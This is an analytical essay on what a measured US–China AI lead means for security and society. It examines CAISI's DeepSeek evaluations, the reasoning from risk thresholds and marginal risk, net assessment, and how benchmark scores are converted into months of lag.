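# What an AI Lead Means: From Measured Capability Gaps to Consequences for Security and Society

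## The question and why a measured lead does not answer it

Governments, companies and researchers regularly compare the artificial intelligence (AI) models of one country with those of another. Since 2025 most of these comparisons have been between American and Chinese models, and they usually report that one side leads by some number of test points, months or downloads. Politicians and analysts then draw conclusions about national security or the economy. When the Chinese startup DeepSeek released its R1 model in January 2025, Senator Chuck Schumer told the Senate within days that people were calling it AI's "Sputnik moment", after the Soviet satellite that many took in 1957 as proof that America was falling behind. Liu and Widder (2026), in *The ‘AI Arms Race’ is Unhinged*, recall the episode and complain that the preoccupation with who is winning leaves basic questions unasked. One such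 question is what follows from being ahead.

On September 30, 2025, the US government published the first comprehensive official comparison of DeepSeek with the best American models, Axios' *AI standards institute sounds alarm over DeepSeek* (2025) reported. It came from the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), part of the Commerce Department's National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST). President Trump's AI Action Plan of July 2025 had directed CAISI to evaluate Chinese models, and CAISI ran 19 tests on three DeepSeek models, three from OpenAI and one from Anthropic. NIST's announcement, *CAISI Evaluation of DeepSeek AI Models Finds Shortcomings and Risks*, reported that DeepSeek lagged in "performance, cost, security and adoption". The best American model won on almost every test, and its lead was largest in software engineering and cyber tasks, where it solved over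 20% more tasks. One American model, GPT-5 mini, did about as well as DeepSeek's best at an average cost 35% lower. CAISI also found that DeepSeek's models were easier to hijack, easier to prompt into giving harmful answers and more likely to repeat Chinese Communist Party narratives, and that their downloads had risen steeply.

In the same announcement, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick said that "American AI dominates" and that DeepSeek trails far behind. He concluded that this weakness "shows why relying on foreign AI is dangerous and shortsighted." Congressman Darin LaHood told Axios he hoped the findings would win support for his bill to ban DeepSeek from government devices.

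### The terms of the comparison

A benchmark is a fixed set of tasks that testers give to every model to compare their scores. According to Tom's Hardware, the 2025 evaluation included mathematics contest problems and tests of programming and general knowledge. A frontier model is one of the most capable models available at a given time, so a model can leave the frontier without getting worse.

Anyone can download, run and modify the parameters of an open-weight model, which are the numbers set in training that determine its answers. DeepSeek's models are open-weight. Most leading American models are closed, so customers can use them only through a service run by the developer or a partner. In Brookings' *Are the US and China really in an AI “race”?* (2026), R. David Edelman, a former White House official, compares using a closed model to going to a restaurant and using an open one to getting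 the recipe. The provider of a closed model can refuse a customer, but nobody can take back an open model once many people have copied it.

The lag is the lead expressed in months. It is the time since the leader had a model that scored the same as the trailing model. CAISI (2026) reported a lag of about eight months for a later model, DeepSeek V4 Pro, because it performed about as well as OpenAI's GPT-5, which was then about eight months old. On the benchmarks that DeepSeek chose for its own report, the same model looked about two months behind.

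### Four steps from a score to a consequence

None of these quantities is a consequence. To get from a score to a claim that somebody will be harmed, or enriched, or defeated, one has to establish four further things:

1. The score reflects a real ability, which the model also has outside the test.
2. Some actor obtains the model and uses it for the purpose in question.
3. The use succeeds against the obstacles and defences it meets in the world.
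4. The result is worse (or better) than it would have been without that model.

Each can fail in ordinary ways. A learner driver who has seen the questions in advance can get full marks on the theory test without knowing who gives way at a roundabout. Models can do something similar. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) lists memorised answers among the causes of inflated scores, and adds that automated tests in controlled settings often overestimate how useful a system is in practice. The same worry applies to tests of social effects. Earlier research reviewed in *Open Benchmark of AI Impact on Humans (ImpactBench)* (2026) warns that scores can be used to support claims about impact that go beyond what the tasks justify.

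A model's ability can also be real but go unused. An accounting firm might buy licences for the best model on the market, but if no partner approves it for client files, the staff will keep using their spreadsheets. The US Action Plan, in the annotated text published by the Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank, as CNAS's *Noteworthy* (2025), identifies the bottleneck as slow adoption, especially by large, established organisations, and not necessarily a shortage of models.

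Someone may also use a model and not get the result they wanted. For example, a swindler might have a model write an email that poses as a company's director and asks for an urgent transfer. If the bookkeeper calls the director before paying, the fraud fails even though the email was flawless.

The last step is to compare what happened with what would have happened with the tools people already had, including other models. This step is the easiest to forget, because a success looks like proof that the AI made a difference. Suppose a tenant asks a chatbot for a letter about a broken boiler, sends it, and gets the boiler repaired. If the free template on the council's website would have worked as well, the chatbot has changed nothing, however good the letter. The same comparison applies when the outcome is harmful.

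If an analyst is 80% confident of each of the four steps, given the ones before it, her confidence in the whole chain should be 0.8⁴, or about 41%. Whether that is enough to act on depends on the harm. A government would be right to act on a much smaller chance of a catastrophe, but not to ban a useful product over a 41% chance of a nuisance. In either case it needs an estimate for every step, and a benchmark score is direct evidence only for the first.

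### What CAISI had measured and what the Secretary assumed

CAISI's September 2025 evidence was strongest on ability. It used private benchmarks as well as public ones, which makes memorised answers less likely. But the hijacked agents did their damage in a simulated environment, and the testers ran downloaded copies of the models instead of DeepSeek's online service, according to TechRepublic's *DeepSeek AI Models Are Easier to Hack Than US Rivals, Warn Researchers*. The difference matters for a claim about danger, because someone who uses DeepSeek's app sends data to servers in China, while someone who runs the model on a private machine sends nothing. Hartford, in *The Demonization of DeepSeek*, accuses NIST of blurring the two cases and points out that the evaluation contains no evidence of backdoors or data theft.

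CAISI used download figures as evidence of actual use. Downloads show interest, but they fall short of the "relying" on foreign AI that Lutnick spoke of. The announcement reports no measurement of whether an attack on a real company would get past that company's own filters, access rules and human checks, so this step is an assumption.

It is harder to judge what users would otherwise have done. CAISI compared DeepSeek with four American models, but only one of them, OpenAI's gpt-oss, was open-weight, and a person who wants a free model to run on a private machine cannot choose GPT-5. Hartford asks why the comparison left out other open models, such as Meta's Llama and those of the French company Mistral. The question is fair, because weaker safeguards might be a feature of open models generally. Lutnick's wording also went well beyond what CAISI tested, because foreign AI includes Mistral's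 models and CAISI had examined only three models from one Chinese firm.

The argument is also odd because most of the lead that Lutnick celebrated was in performance. Poor performance is a reason to buy a different model, but it does not in itself endanger anyone. The security findings are relevant to danger, but they would be equally relevant if DeepSeek had scored highest in mathematics.

CAISI itself was more careful, and its caveats are hard to reconcile with the claim that "American AI dominates". The announcement says the shortcomings "may pose" a risk. The full evaluation, as MeriTalk quotes it, says it does not assert that any model is superior "on any specific task or in general" and describes its measurements as "known to have methodological limitations".

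Lutnick could answer that officials cannot wait for every step to be proved. The usual precedent is Huawei, the Chinese maker of telecommunications equipment. A congressional committee warned about its products in 2012, but small carriers kept buying them because they were cheap and worked, and Congress later had to fund a $5 billion programme to remove them. The House Homeland Security Committee (2026), in a joint investigation with the House's China committee, argues that AI models are following the same path and would be harder to trace and replace. This is a serious argument for warning early, but it depends on how heavily American firms come to rely on these models, which has little to do with how far DeepSeek trails on a benchmark.

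### Four consequences, and what a lead has to do with each

People who say that a lead matters usually have one of four consequences in mind, and the lead plays a different part in each.

Misuse by criminals or terrorists depends on what a model can do and who can get it, not on how it ranks against other models. Someone planning to break into a computer system needs only a model that is good enough for the task, whichever country built it. The House Homeland Security Committee reports that the newest open-weight model from Zhipu, another Chinese developer, can build complete cyber exploits at a level comparable to an American model that its developer had judged too dangerous for general release five months earlier. Users can remove the Zhipu model's safeguards for a few thousand dollars. Some misuse requires less capable models. In the Brookings discussion, Edelman observes that models speed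 up scams simply by being "pretty good" at producing convincing documents.

Lutnick was concerned with harm to people who use a rival's models. Their software might be insecure, the answers they get might be slanted, or their supplier might one day change the terms. A smaller lag can make this worse, since better models attract more customers. Lutnick took DeepSeek's distance from the frontier as a sign of danger. Fourteen months later, the House Homeland Security Committee saw danger in Chinese models being too close to the frontier, writing that the assumption that they would stay "safely six months behind" no longer held in areas such as cybersecurity. The two statements are compatible, because Lutnick's concerns the people who rely on the models and the committee's concerns what the models can do in anyone's hands. But if a long lag and a short one both count as alarming, the argument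 for alarm must rest on something other than the length of the lag.

A shift in economic or military power depends on AI being used across whole industries and armed forces. CNAS's edition of the Action Plan says the country with "the largest AI ecosystem" will set global standards and gain economic and military benefits. The largest ecosystem need not contain the best model. The official summary, the White House's *America's AI Action Plan*, credits "the uses of technology that create economic growth". Osaji (2026), in *China Is Running a Different AI Race*, argues that Beijing is promoting cheap, open-weight systems abroad because it believes a country can dominate AI without owning the strongest model.

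The most ambitious claim is that a lead can bring a lasting strategic advantage. On this view, whoever is ahead at some critical moment will stay ahead, perhaps because AI by then does much of the work of improving AI, so that a head start of a few months grows instead of shrinking. If this is right, the length of the lead matters far more than it does for misuse. Kyle Chan of Brookings describes American developers as racing to be first to artificial general intelligence, AI that can do any cognitive task a human can. Edelman doubts that there will be a recognisable finishing line, because he expects neither a sudden change nor an announcement.

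### Who makes the comparisons

Nearly everyone who measures the gap has some stake in its size. The measurements can still be right, but this is a reason to look at who picked the tests and who decided to publish the results.

CAISI began in 2023 as the AI Safety Institute under President Biden, and Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick restructured and renamed it in June 2025, according to the House Science, Space, and Technology Committee's *Advancing America’s AI Action Plan* (2026). The U.S. Department of Commerce's *Statement from U.S. Secretary of Commerce Howard Lutnick* lists its new tasks, which include assessing "adversary" systems and the state of international competition, and helping to "ensure US dominance of international AI standards". CAISI is therefore part of a government with a stake in its comparisons, but its results have not always favored American models. In 2026 it found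 DeepSeek V4 Pro cheaper to run than the most comparable American model on five of seven benchmarks, the reverse of its 2025 finding on cost, and it had committed to its set of benchmarks in advance. Politics may have more influence on which results are published and when. Just Security's *Test, Standardize, Restrict*, whose author formerly led AI diplomacy at the State Department, says that CAISI tested DeepSeek-R1 within a week of its release and that the results then stayed inside the Commerce Department for months.

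Britain's AI Security Institute (UK AISI) tests frontier models for dangerous capabilities, so it cares more about what a model can do than about who made it. According to Just Security, the institute's published tests covered only American systems until 2026. Independent evaluators such as METR, a nonprofit research group, don't represent any country, but their time is limited. METR spent roughly one workday per model drawing out the abilities of a group of DeepSeek and Qwen models (Qwen is made by the Chinese company Alibaba), less than it had spent on some earlier models. A hurried test can make a model look weaker than it is.

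Think tanks generally publish to recommend something. The Just Security article, whose author has also written on the subject for CNAS, recommends restrictions on Chinese models and tighter export controls. At Brookings, Edelman, who thinks Americans make too much of the race, calls it a "rationalization of policy" on the US side and says that estimates of the lead range from three to 18 months, depending on whom you ask. Figures in the press also vary. In October 2026, *China narrowing AI gap with US* (2026), in the state-owned China Daily, put the performance gap at around 3%, the lowest on record. Seven weeks later, *Beijing's AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind* (Ahmed, 2026) gave a possible lag of up to nine months. Both figures could be correct, since one measures performance and the other measures time.

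Companies have the most obvious interest. Developers choose which scores to advertise, and the scores DeepSeek chose made its lag look six months shorter. Jensen Huang, while head of the chipmaker Nvidia, dismissed the worries about Chinese models and said that excellent open models "should be used". Nvidia sells the chips that run such models. Hartford, who calls the 2025 evaluation a "hit piece", says at the end of his essay that he builds uncensored open models.

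## Choosing the test: which capability differences matter

Suppose an analyst accepts that the best Chinese model is eight months behind the best American one. She still needs a standard for deciding whether eight months is a lot. Someone who fears a terrorist attack should use a different standard from someone who fears losing a naval war. In many disputes about the AI race, people seem to have chosen different standards without noticing.

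### Capability thresholds

Misuse risk depends on what a model can do, not on its rank, so the natural standard is a capability threshold. This is the level of ability at which the worst person likely to get hold of a model can do serious harm with it.

A steady lead therefore delays public access to a dangerous ability but doesn't prevent it. Suppose the leading closed model crosses a threshold in March and open-weight models stay exactly eight months behind. In November, anyone can download a model with the dangerous ability, even though the lag hasn't changed. The length of the lag determines only when this happens, and so how long defenders have to prepare.

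Tarun Chhabra, Anthropic's head of national security policy, made this point in a 2026 podcast discussion at Stanford, the Freeman Spogli Institute's *Anthropic, OpenAI, and the New Frontier of Artificial Intelligence in National Security*. He put the American lead at six to nine months and said that even if it holds, "once you hit certain thresholds of absolute capability, that does become a concern". He also thinks the lead itself matters for national security, and estimates that it would be about 18 months if Chinese developers did not train their models on the answers of American ones (distillation). These are different dangers, because the lead affects what one state can do to another, while the thresholds concern what anyone can do. Anthropic competes with the Chinese developers, which is a reason to check his figures, but the argument about thresholds does not depend on them.

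Several developers have written thresholds into their safety policies as if-then commitments. For instance, if tests show that a model can meaningfully help a novice make a biological weapon, the company must tighten security and monitor use. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, OpenAI's policy has a "High" level for models that could amplify existing routes to severe harm and a "Critical" level for models that could open unprecedented ones. At the Critical level, OpenAI would halt development until it had adequate safeguards. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry association, describes such policies as covering a narrow set of severe and irreversible risks.

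It is hard to know where the threshold lies. When Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 in May 2025, it switched on stronger protections without establishing that the model needed them (Williams, Dreksler and colleagues, *Assessing Risk Relative to Competitors*, 2025). Two other developers, xAI and Magic, set their thresholds at benchmark scores, which are easy to read but may not reflect a real ability. Unlike aviation and nuclear safety rules, AI developers typically don't put a number on acceptable risk. In *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025), every company scored below 25% for defining the risk it tolerates in terms outsiders can verify.

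A threshold also restrains only the developer that adopts it. Williams and colleagues counted thirteen organisations with a published safety policy in October 2025. One of them, the Shanghai AI Lab, was Chinese, and neither DeepSeek nor Alibaba was on the list. Some harms have no meaningful threshold. Fraud was always possible, and it gets a little easier with each better model and a little more common with each new user.

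Even where a threshold makes sense, it usually includes a comparison. Amazon's threshold for biological and similar weapons is whether a model gives "material 'uplift' in excess of other publicly available research or existing tools". To apply it, an evaluator has to know what people could do with that research and those tools.

### Marginal risk

Marginal risk is the risk that a model adds beyond what existing tools and other models already make possible. The fullest account is *On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models* (Kapoor, Bommasani and colleagues, 2024), written while governments were deciding how to treat open-weight models. Some researchers had shown that these models could give accurate information about dangerous pathogens, and others had replied that the same information was on the internet. The paper sets out six steps to make such disputes easier to resolve. One of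 its test cases is software that finds security holes automatically.

1. Identify the threat, including who would attack and with what resources. Here the attackers could be lone hackers, small groups or states.
2. Establish the risk that exists without open models. Attackers already had automated tools for finding flaws, and they needed only one flaw where defenders had to close all of them.
3. Describe the existing defences. Companies layer their protections, run the same tools on their own software and pay outsiders who report flaws.
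4. Look for evidence that open models add to the risk. In early 2024 Kapoor's team knew of no malicious user who had automated the search successfully with an open model.
5. Ask how easily defenders could respond to any added risk. They could use language models too, and they have better access to their own systems than an attacker does.
6. State the assumptions. The team assumed that defenders would keep the better tools and use them, and that improving models would not shift the balance dramatically towards attackers.

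The team concluded that the marginal risk was low, but the same steps led it to the opposite conclusion about sexual images of real people made without their consent. People had long made these with Photoshop, but now someone could tune an open image model to a particular person, and others with no skill could then use it. Websites could limit the spread of the images but could hardly prevent people from making them, and there were already victims.

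The conclusion about security holes is now out of date. By late 2026 the open-weight Zhipu model that worried the House committees could build complete exploits, so the evidence at step 4 has changed and the last assumption at step 6 looks doubtful. The method is still useful because it shows which parts of the analysis to rewrite. It is also demanding. Kapoor and colleagues applied it to seven earlier studies of misuse and found six incomplete. *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (2026) still listed the added risk of open-weight models, compared with closed ones, as unclear. The six steps do not settle whether to release a model, since they leave out its benefits, and they cannot identify a danger that nobody has thought of.

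*Risk thresholds for frontier AI* (2024) recommends using marginal risk where AI worsens an existing danger, such as cyberattacks, but not where it creates a new one, such as an AI system beyond human control. Marginal risk should be measured as an absolute increase, because 5% more deaths from heart attacks is far worse than 5% more deaths from shark attacks.

Most of the criticism concerns the baseline. Suppose each new model adds 2% to the damage from some crime, compared with the model before it. A regulator who tolerates any increase below 5% will approve each one, and after twelve releases the damage will be 27% higher. *Intolerable Risk Threshold Recommendations for Artificial Intelligence* (2025) calls it a "slippery slope" to judge a new open release against the previous one. *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (2026) contrasts the practice with that of older safety-critical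 industries, which use a fixed baseline.

Williams and colleagues found that at least six of the thirteen safety policies made some allowance for how a company compares with its competitors. In the versions then in force, Anthropic and OpenAI reasoned that strict safeguards on their own model reduce the total risk very little if a rival has released an equally dangerous model with weaker safeguards. Williams and colleagues reply that, for misuse, this is true only if criminals know about the rival's model, can switch to it easily and gain nothing from using the two together. For accidents such as bad medical advice, it is probably false, because the harm grows with the number of people who use unsafe models. They also doubt that an airline could persuade its regulator to relax the rules because a competitor had killed more passengers.

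One reply to the frog objection is to use a fixed baseline. *Distinguishing Pre-AI and Post-AI Baselines in Marginal Risk Reporting* recommends that developers state whether they are comparing with a world before modern AI (2023 technology, say) or with the riskiest models already available, and that they prepare to reduce total risk before it becomes unacceptable. Against a baseline from before the first release, the twelfth model in the example shows the full 27%. The objection applies less to Kapoor's team than to the companies, because the baseline in step 2 is a world with no open models, which doesn't change with each open release. OpenAI instead promises to stay more protective than the rival and to announce any relaxation. This slows a race to the bottom but doesn't stop it, because if one competitor keeps lowering its protections, the others can lower theirs too and still be slightly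 more protective.

The fixed baseline shows the total danger AI has added, and the moving baseline shows whether blocking this particular model would help. A government that uses only the moving baseline may never find a model worth blocking.

### Relative position and net assessment

Thresholds and marginal risk don't capture rivalry between states. If two navies hunt each other's submarines, each one's safety depends on how its sensors compare with the other's stealth, so a gain for one is a loss for the other. In such cases the size of a lead matters, provided that someone can translate it into a likely outcome.

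Military analysts call this translation net assessment, and the Pentagon set up an office for it in 1973 under Andrew Marshall. The analyst asks how a particular conflict between two forces would probably go, given their training, supplies, geography and plans as well as how many tanks and other weapons they have.

The "missile gap" of 1957–61 was a misleading count. The Soviet Union tested an intercontinental missile in August 1957 and launched Sputnik that October. American intelligence agencies could see little of what the Soviets had deployed, so they estimated what Soviet industry could produce. In 1958 they judged that Moscow could have 500 such missiles by 1961 or 1962. John F. Kennedy made the gap an issue in his 1960 presidential campaign. In September 1961, using satellite photographs, the agencies put the Soviet force at 10 to 25 launchers.

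The count was badly wrong, but even a correct count would not have shown how much danger the United States was in. People feared a surprise attack that would leave the country unable to strike back. That risk depended on how many American bombers would survive on their airfields and whether the Soviets could find American missile submarines. The fear was not foolish, since several hundred Soviet missiles might well have threatened the bombers. In October 1961, Roswell Gilpatric, the deputy secretary of defense, answered the alarm by comparing outcomes. He said the American forces left after a Soviet first strike would be at least as destructive as everything the Soviets could launch in that strike.

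AI comparisons use similar counts. JPMorganChase's *Beyond the Benchmarks* (2026) puts installed data-centre capacity at 53.7 gigawatts in the United States and 31.9 in China, a ratio of nearly 1.7 to 1. The bank also cites estimates that up to 80% of China's data centres may be idle, partly because they lack advanced chips. If that is even roughly right, the American lead in usable capacity is much larger than 1.7 to 1.

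A lead in model quality is harder to translate into consequences. *AI and International Security* (Pruet, Makanju and colleagues, 2026), a paper from OpenAI, describes one way it could matter. In a military campaign, an attractive move, such as rerouting supplies, can be a trap that closes only several decisions later. Suppose, using invented numbers, that the trap closes at the eleventh decision. A side whose AI can reliably look twelve decisions ahead can set it, and an opponent who sees only ten ahead will walk in. If the opponent sees eleven ahead, the trap fails. If one side sees eight ahead and the other six, the margin is still two, but neither can see the trap. The value of a lead therefore depends on whether it lets one side foresee something useful that the other cannot.

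Pruet and colleagues also describe different ways AI might improve as developers spend more on computing. If it improves gradually, a country that is behind loses little by waiting. But if it improves in jumps, and the leader might soon gain a decisive advantage, the country behind has a reason to attack first, so a lead can make the leader less safe. They also describe an intermediate case, "spiky" AI that is extraordinary in a few areas such as cybersecurity. An average over many benchmarks would then be a poor guide to the balance of power between two states.

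Net assessment needs a scenario, and there is no agreed scenario for AI. Cold War analysts could calculate how many airfields a given number of missiles would destroy, but there is no comparable calculation for a model that is eight months ahead at programming. Analysts can also apply the relative test where it doesn't belong. For example, a Chinese model that diagnoses cancer more accurately does not make any American patient worse off.

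### Functions of the state

Pruet and colleagues interviewed senior national security figures and experts on the economic effects of AI. Their main proposal is to sort the effects of AI by three needs of a state: to deter attacks and project force, to have the resources on which national power rests, and to understand its rivals and adapt in time. Under each heading they list the technical questions whose answers would change the assessment.

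In *Preserving Security in a World with Powerful AI*, Generous, Cook and Pruet (2025), writing at Los Alamos National Laboratory, describe the problem as two clocks that used to keep time with each other, one for building weapons and one for scientific progress. Construction of the first Columbia-class submarine began in 2020 and should end in 2031, and the class is to serve until late in the century. Nuclear submarines deter only while they are hard to find, so the paper's example for deterrence is undersea sensing. If AI made progress in that field ten times faster from 2030, by 2040 the field would have advanced as far as it would have in a century at the old rate. AI has already produced jumps in some sciences. Between 1994 and 2016, the accuracy of predictions for the most complex proteins rose from about 14% to 32%. At that rate, it would have taken until the 2070s to reach what the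 AI system AlphaFold achieved within a few years. This comparison uses a hand-picked success and a straight-line forecast, so it shows that such jumps can happen but is weak evidence of how often they will.

Pruet and colleagues ask whether a country with ten times the computing power of an adversary would make discoveries decisively faster. They suggest tracking how much model output a country can sustain at a given quality ("National Inference Compute") and how long it would take to redirect its computers in an emergency ("Compute Mobilization Latency"). Generous and colleagues explain why the amount of output could matter so much. For some problems, such as finding an algorithm that breaks a code, checking an answer is easy. A team of six experts might produce one promising idea a year for about a million dollars, while AI agents could generate and test a thousand candidate algorithms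 for a few hundred dollars. A system can then be worth using even if each attempt is very unlikely to succeed. A country whose model is half as likely to succeed at each attempt can also roughly make up the difference by running it twice as often, which a comparison of model scores would not show.

The third function, understanding the competitive environment, includes keeping secrets and uncovering those of others. A state could lose a secret without any theft if an AI system worked out protected information from facts that nobody thought to protect, or rediscovered a weapons designer's trick from the physics.

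This scheme is better at identifying consequences than at measuring them. It includes no way to weigh one function against another, and its computing metrics are proposals without figures. OpenAI needs enormous amounts of computing power, so it also has an interest in governments treating computing power as a national resource. Several interviewees thought adoption would be the decisive factor. Richard Danzig, a former secretary of the Navy, compared a military that cannot absorb AI to a guest at a feast whose jaw is wired shut.

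JPMorganChase instead looks for indicators that change before the models do, across seven dimensions of the competition: policy, hardware, models and software, energy, finance, socioeconomics, and military and security. Examples include whether Chinese firms can make advanced chips in volume without the most advanced lithography machines, and how much it costs to run each side's models. In 2025 China generated 10,707 terawatt-hours of electricity and the United States 4,670, and the bank argues that such differences shape the competition years before they appear in benchmark results.

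These indicators are easier to quantify than OpenAI's questions and, unlike benchmarks, they look ahead. But they are indicators of who will lead, and whether leading has the claimed effect remains open. China's electricity also powers aluminium smelters, so not all of it is available for AI. The bank's overall scorecard rests on its authors' qualitative judgement, as they acknowledge. An analyst could reasonably combine the two approaches by first choosing a state function that might be in danger and then looking for an indicator that would change before the damage was done.

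### The same eight months under each test

CAISI's estimate that the open-weight DeepSeek V4 Pro was about eight months behind the frontier makes a convenient test case.

For a capability threshold, it matters that V4 Pro performs about as well as GPT-5 and that anyone can download it, but the eight-month lag does not matter. OpenAI released GPT-5 with its heavier safeguards against biological misuse as a precaution, without firm evidence that the model had reached the High level. If GPT-5 had reached that level, V4 Pro may have too, and people can run it without a company monitoring or restricting their use. If GPT-5 was below it, V4 Pro gives little cause for alarm about biological misuse. The evidence is indirect in either case, because CAISI's benchmarks covered cybersecurity, software engineering, natural sciences, abstract reasoning and mathematics, and equal scores on those do not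 prove equal usefulness to someone making a weapon.

Marginal risk depends on a different gap, the one between V4 Pro and the best model that the same criminal could already use. GPT-5 was on sale, but OpenAI trains it to refuse harmful requests and can ban a customer. Earlier open-weight models are therefore the better baseline, and the lag behind American closed models doesn't measure how much V4 Pro improved on them. If it was only slightly better than the best of them, it added only a little risk, even if the total was already too high. *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (2026) proposes basing the precautions for an open release on how the model compares with the closed frontier, with the most intensive checks for models that exceed it. V4 Pro would not receive those checks, which seems a mistake for misuse, since a model can be eight months behind systems that criminals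 cannot freely use and still be well ahead of everything they have.

When the concern is rivalry between states, the lag is at least a relevant measure, and it favours the United States. The size of the advantage depends on whether the newest American models can do anything useful in a conflict that GPT-5 can't, and on whether either side's forces use the models its companies build. If the American military took two years to approve a new model, it would be using one older than the American equivalent of V4 Pro.

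Sorting by function takes into account which chips a model was trained on, which the lag does not measure. DeepSeek reportedly trained V4 on chips from Huawei, and JPMorganChase is watching the model partly because it could mean China depends less on Nvidia. If so, Washington has less to withhold, which affects China's national resources whether the model is eight months behind or two. A later Chinese model could be a year behind and still be worse news for Washington than V4 if its developer had trained it entirely on chips that China could make in large numbers.

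## Measuring the lead in points and months

CAISI estimated the eight-month gap for DeepSeek V4 Pro by combining each model's benchmark answers into a single capability score and comparing the two countries' scores over time. Another careful evaluator could have made several choices in this method differently, and some of them could change the estimate by months.

### From answers to a capability score

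CAISI borrowed its method, item response theory, from school and psychological testing. Suppose one pupil gets 60% on an easy paper and another gets 60% on a hard one. The percentages don't show who is better at the subject. But if enough other pupils have taken both papers, a statistician can estimate how hard each question is, and from that how able each pupil is. CAISI treats the models as pupils and the benchmark tasks as questions. Each model has an ability θ, each task has a difficulty δ, and the probability that the model solves the task is

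p = σ(θ − δ), where σ(x) = 1 / (1 + e⁻ˣ).

A model whose ability (θ) equals a task's difficulty (δ) has a 50% chance of success. The odds of success, p / (1 − p), equal e^(θ − δ), so a fixed gain in ability multiplies the odds by the same factor on every task. A computer then searches for the abilities and difficulties that best fit the record of successes and failures, which for the V4 Pro evaluation covered 16 benchmarks and 35 models.

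CAISI reports abilities on a scale where a 200-point increase triples a model's odds of solving a task. The scale has no natural zero. Adding 1,000 points to the score of every model and every task would not change any predictions, so only differences between scores are meaningful.

CAISI gave equal weight to each of its five domains and, within each domain, to each benchmark. Otherwise, a programming test with 489 tasks would count for far more than a mathematics test with 30.

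OpenAI's GPT-5.5 scored 1260 points, Anthropic's Opus 4.6 scored 999, and DeepSeek V4 Pro scored 800. GPT-5.4 mini, a cheap OpenAI model, scored 749.

### What a lead of 460 points means

Every 200 points triples the odds of success, so GPT-5.5's 460-point lead over V4 Pro makes its odds on any given task about 12.5 times as good (3^2.3). CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026), on a later Chinese model, gives the scale as tenfold odds per 400 points, which would make the ratio about 14. The threefold figure is probably rounded, and the difference hardly matters here.

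A ratio of odds is hard to picture, so it helps to turn it back into success rates.

| V4 Pro solves | Its odds | Odds × 12.5 | GPT-5.5 solves |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 0.0101 | 0.126 | 11% |
| 50% | 1 | 12.5 | 93% |
| 97% | 32.3 | 404 | 99.8% |

The same lead can be very large or almost invisible, depending on how hard the task is. Suppose a security team wants to search 1,000 programs for flaws, and V4 Pro has a 1% chance of finding one in each program per try. With one try per program, V4 Pro would find about 10 flaws and GPT-5.5 about 112. On tasks of medium difficulty, V4 Pro would succeed about half the time, while GPT-5.5 would be fairly dependable. On easy tasks, such as summarising a routine letter, few users would notice any difference.

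A small difference in accuracy can grow when a job has many steps. If a job takes 20 steps and one mistake ruins it, a model that gets each step right 97% of the time finishes 54% of jobs, and one that gets each step right 99.8% of the time finishes about 96%. This calculation exaggerates the gap because it assumes that mistakes are independent and that the model never notices and repairs one. Still, a near tie on short questions may matter when the concern is long tasks.

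### From points to months

CAISI converted points into months in two ways. The first was to count back to the release of GPT-5. The second was to plot each country's record-setting models by release date, fit a straight line to each set by least squares, and measure the lag as the horizontal distance between the two lines. Both methods gave a lag of roughly eight months.

If the American frontier stood near 800 points in August 2025 and reached 1260 in April 2026, it rose by almost 58 points a month. CAISI puts the statistical uncertainty of V4 Pro's score at 28 points either way, or about half a month of progress at that rate.

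If an American company released a vastly better model tomorrow, the gap in points would jump, but counting back to an equal model would still put V4 Pro eight months behind, because it would still match GPT-5. *Have Chinese AI Models Caught Up to the US Frontier?* (scaling01, 2026) separates this backward-looking gap from a forward-looking one, the time the follower will need to reach the leader's present score. By the pseudonymous analyst's trend lines in July 2026, Chinese models were six months behind, looking backward, and would reach the level of Anthropic's Mythos Preview in March 2027, 11 months after its launch. The 11-month figure is a forecast, with a range of about nine to 14 months, but it is closer to what people seem to mean when they ask how long a lead will last.

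### How the choice of tests changes the lag

On the tests DeepSeek selected for its own report, V4 Pro was about level with models two months old. CAISI's scores for the same model show how much the choice of tests matters.

| Domain | Test | GPT-5.5 | V4 Pro |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cybersecurity | CTF-Archive-Diamond | 71% | 32% |
| Software engineering | PortBench | 78% | 44% |
| Software engineering | SWE-Bench Verified | 81% | 74% |
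| Abstract reasoning | ARC-AGI-2 | 79% | 46% |
| Natural sciences | GPQA-Diamond | 96% | 90% |
| Natural sciences | FrontierScience | 79% | 74% |
| Mathematics | OTIS-AIME 2025 | 100% | 97% |
| Mathematics | SMT 2025 | 99% | 96% |
| Mathematics | PUMaC 2024 | 96% | 96% |

The models nearly tie in mathematics and are close in science, but they are far apart at breaking into practice systems, rewriting a program in another language (PortBench) and solving abstract puzzles. The size of the lead therefore depends on the test, ranging from no meaningful lead in mathematics to a huge one in cybersecurity.

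The mathematics scores provide little evidence about the size of the lead. OTIS-AIME has 30 problems, so the gap between the models is about one problem. When both models get nearly everything right, a test can't show how much better one of them is.

Odds 12.5 times as good can produce a score of only 79% against 46%, where the odds differ by a factor of 4.4, largely because a benchmark mixes easy and hard tasks. If a test contained equal numbers of the three kinds of task in the earlier table, V4 Pro would score 49% and GPT-5.5 68%, and the odds computed from those totals would differ by a factor of only 2.2. A modest gap in total score can therefore hide a large gap on the hard tasks.

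The size of the lead also depends on how the tests are weighted. GPT-5.5's average lead in the table is 14 percentage points over the nine tests and 20 over the five domains. The domain average is higher because the three mathematics tests share one fifth of the weight, while ARC-AGI-2 gets a fifth to itself. Without abstract reasoning, the average over the other four domains is 17 points. These choices also affect CAISI's more elaborate statistical fit.

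V4 Pro matches GPT-5 overall, but not on every test. In December 2025 CAISI published scores for GPT-5 on four of the tests in the table, and V4 Pro did better on all four: 74% against 63% on SWE-Bench Verified, 90% against 87% on GPQA, and 96–97% against 92% on two of the mathematics tests. Unless CAISI changed its settings between the two evaluations, V4 Pro must have done worse than GPT-5 on other tests for the two to come out level. A government worried about one ability needs the score for that ability, because "as good as GPT-5" describes an average across tests.

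### Memorised answers or a real weakness

One explanation for the uneven scores is contamination, the presence of test questions in a model's training data. PortBench is not public, and outsiders have had little access to the ARC-AGI-2 questions that CAISI used. V4 Pro did poorly on both and much better on the public SWE-Bench, as one would expect if its training data included public answers.

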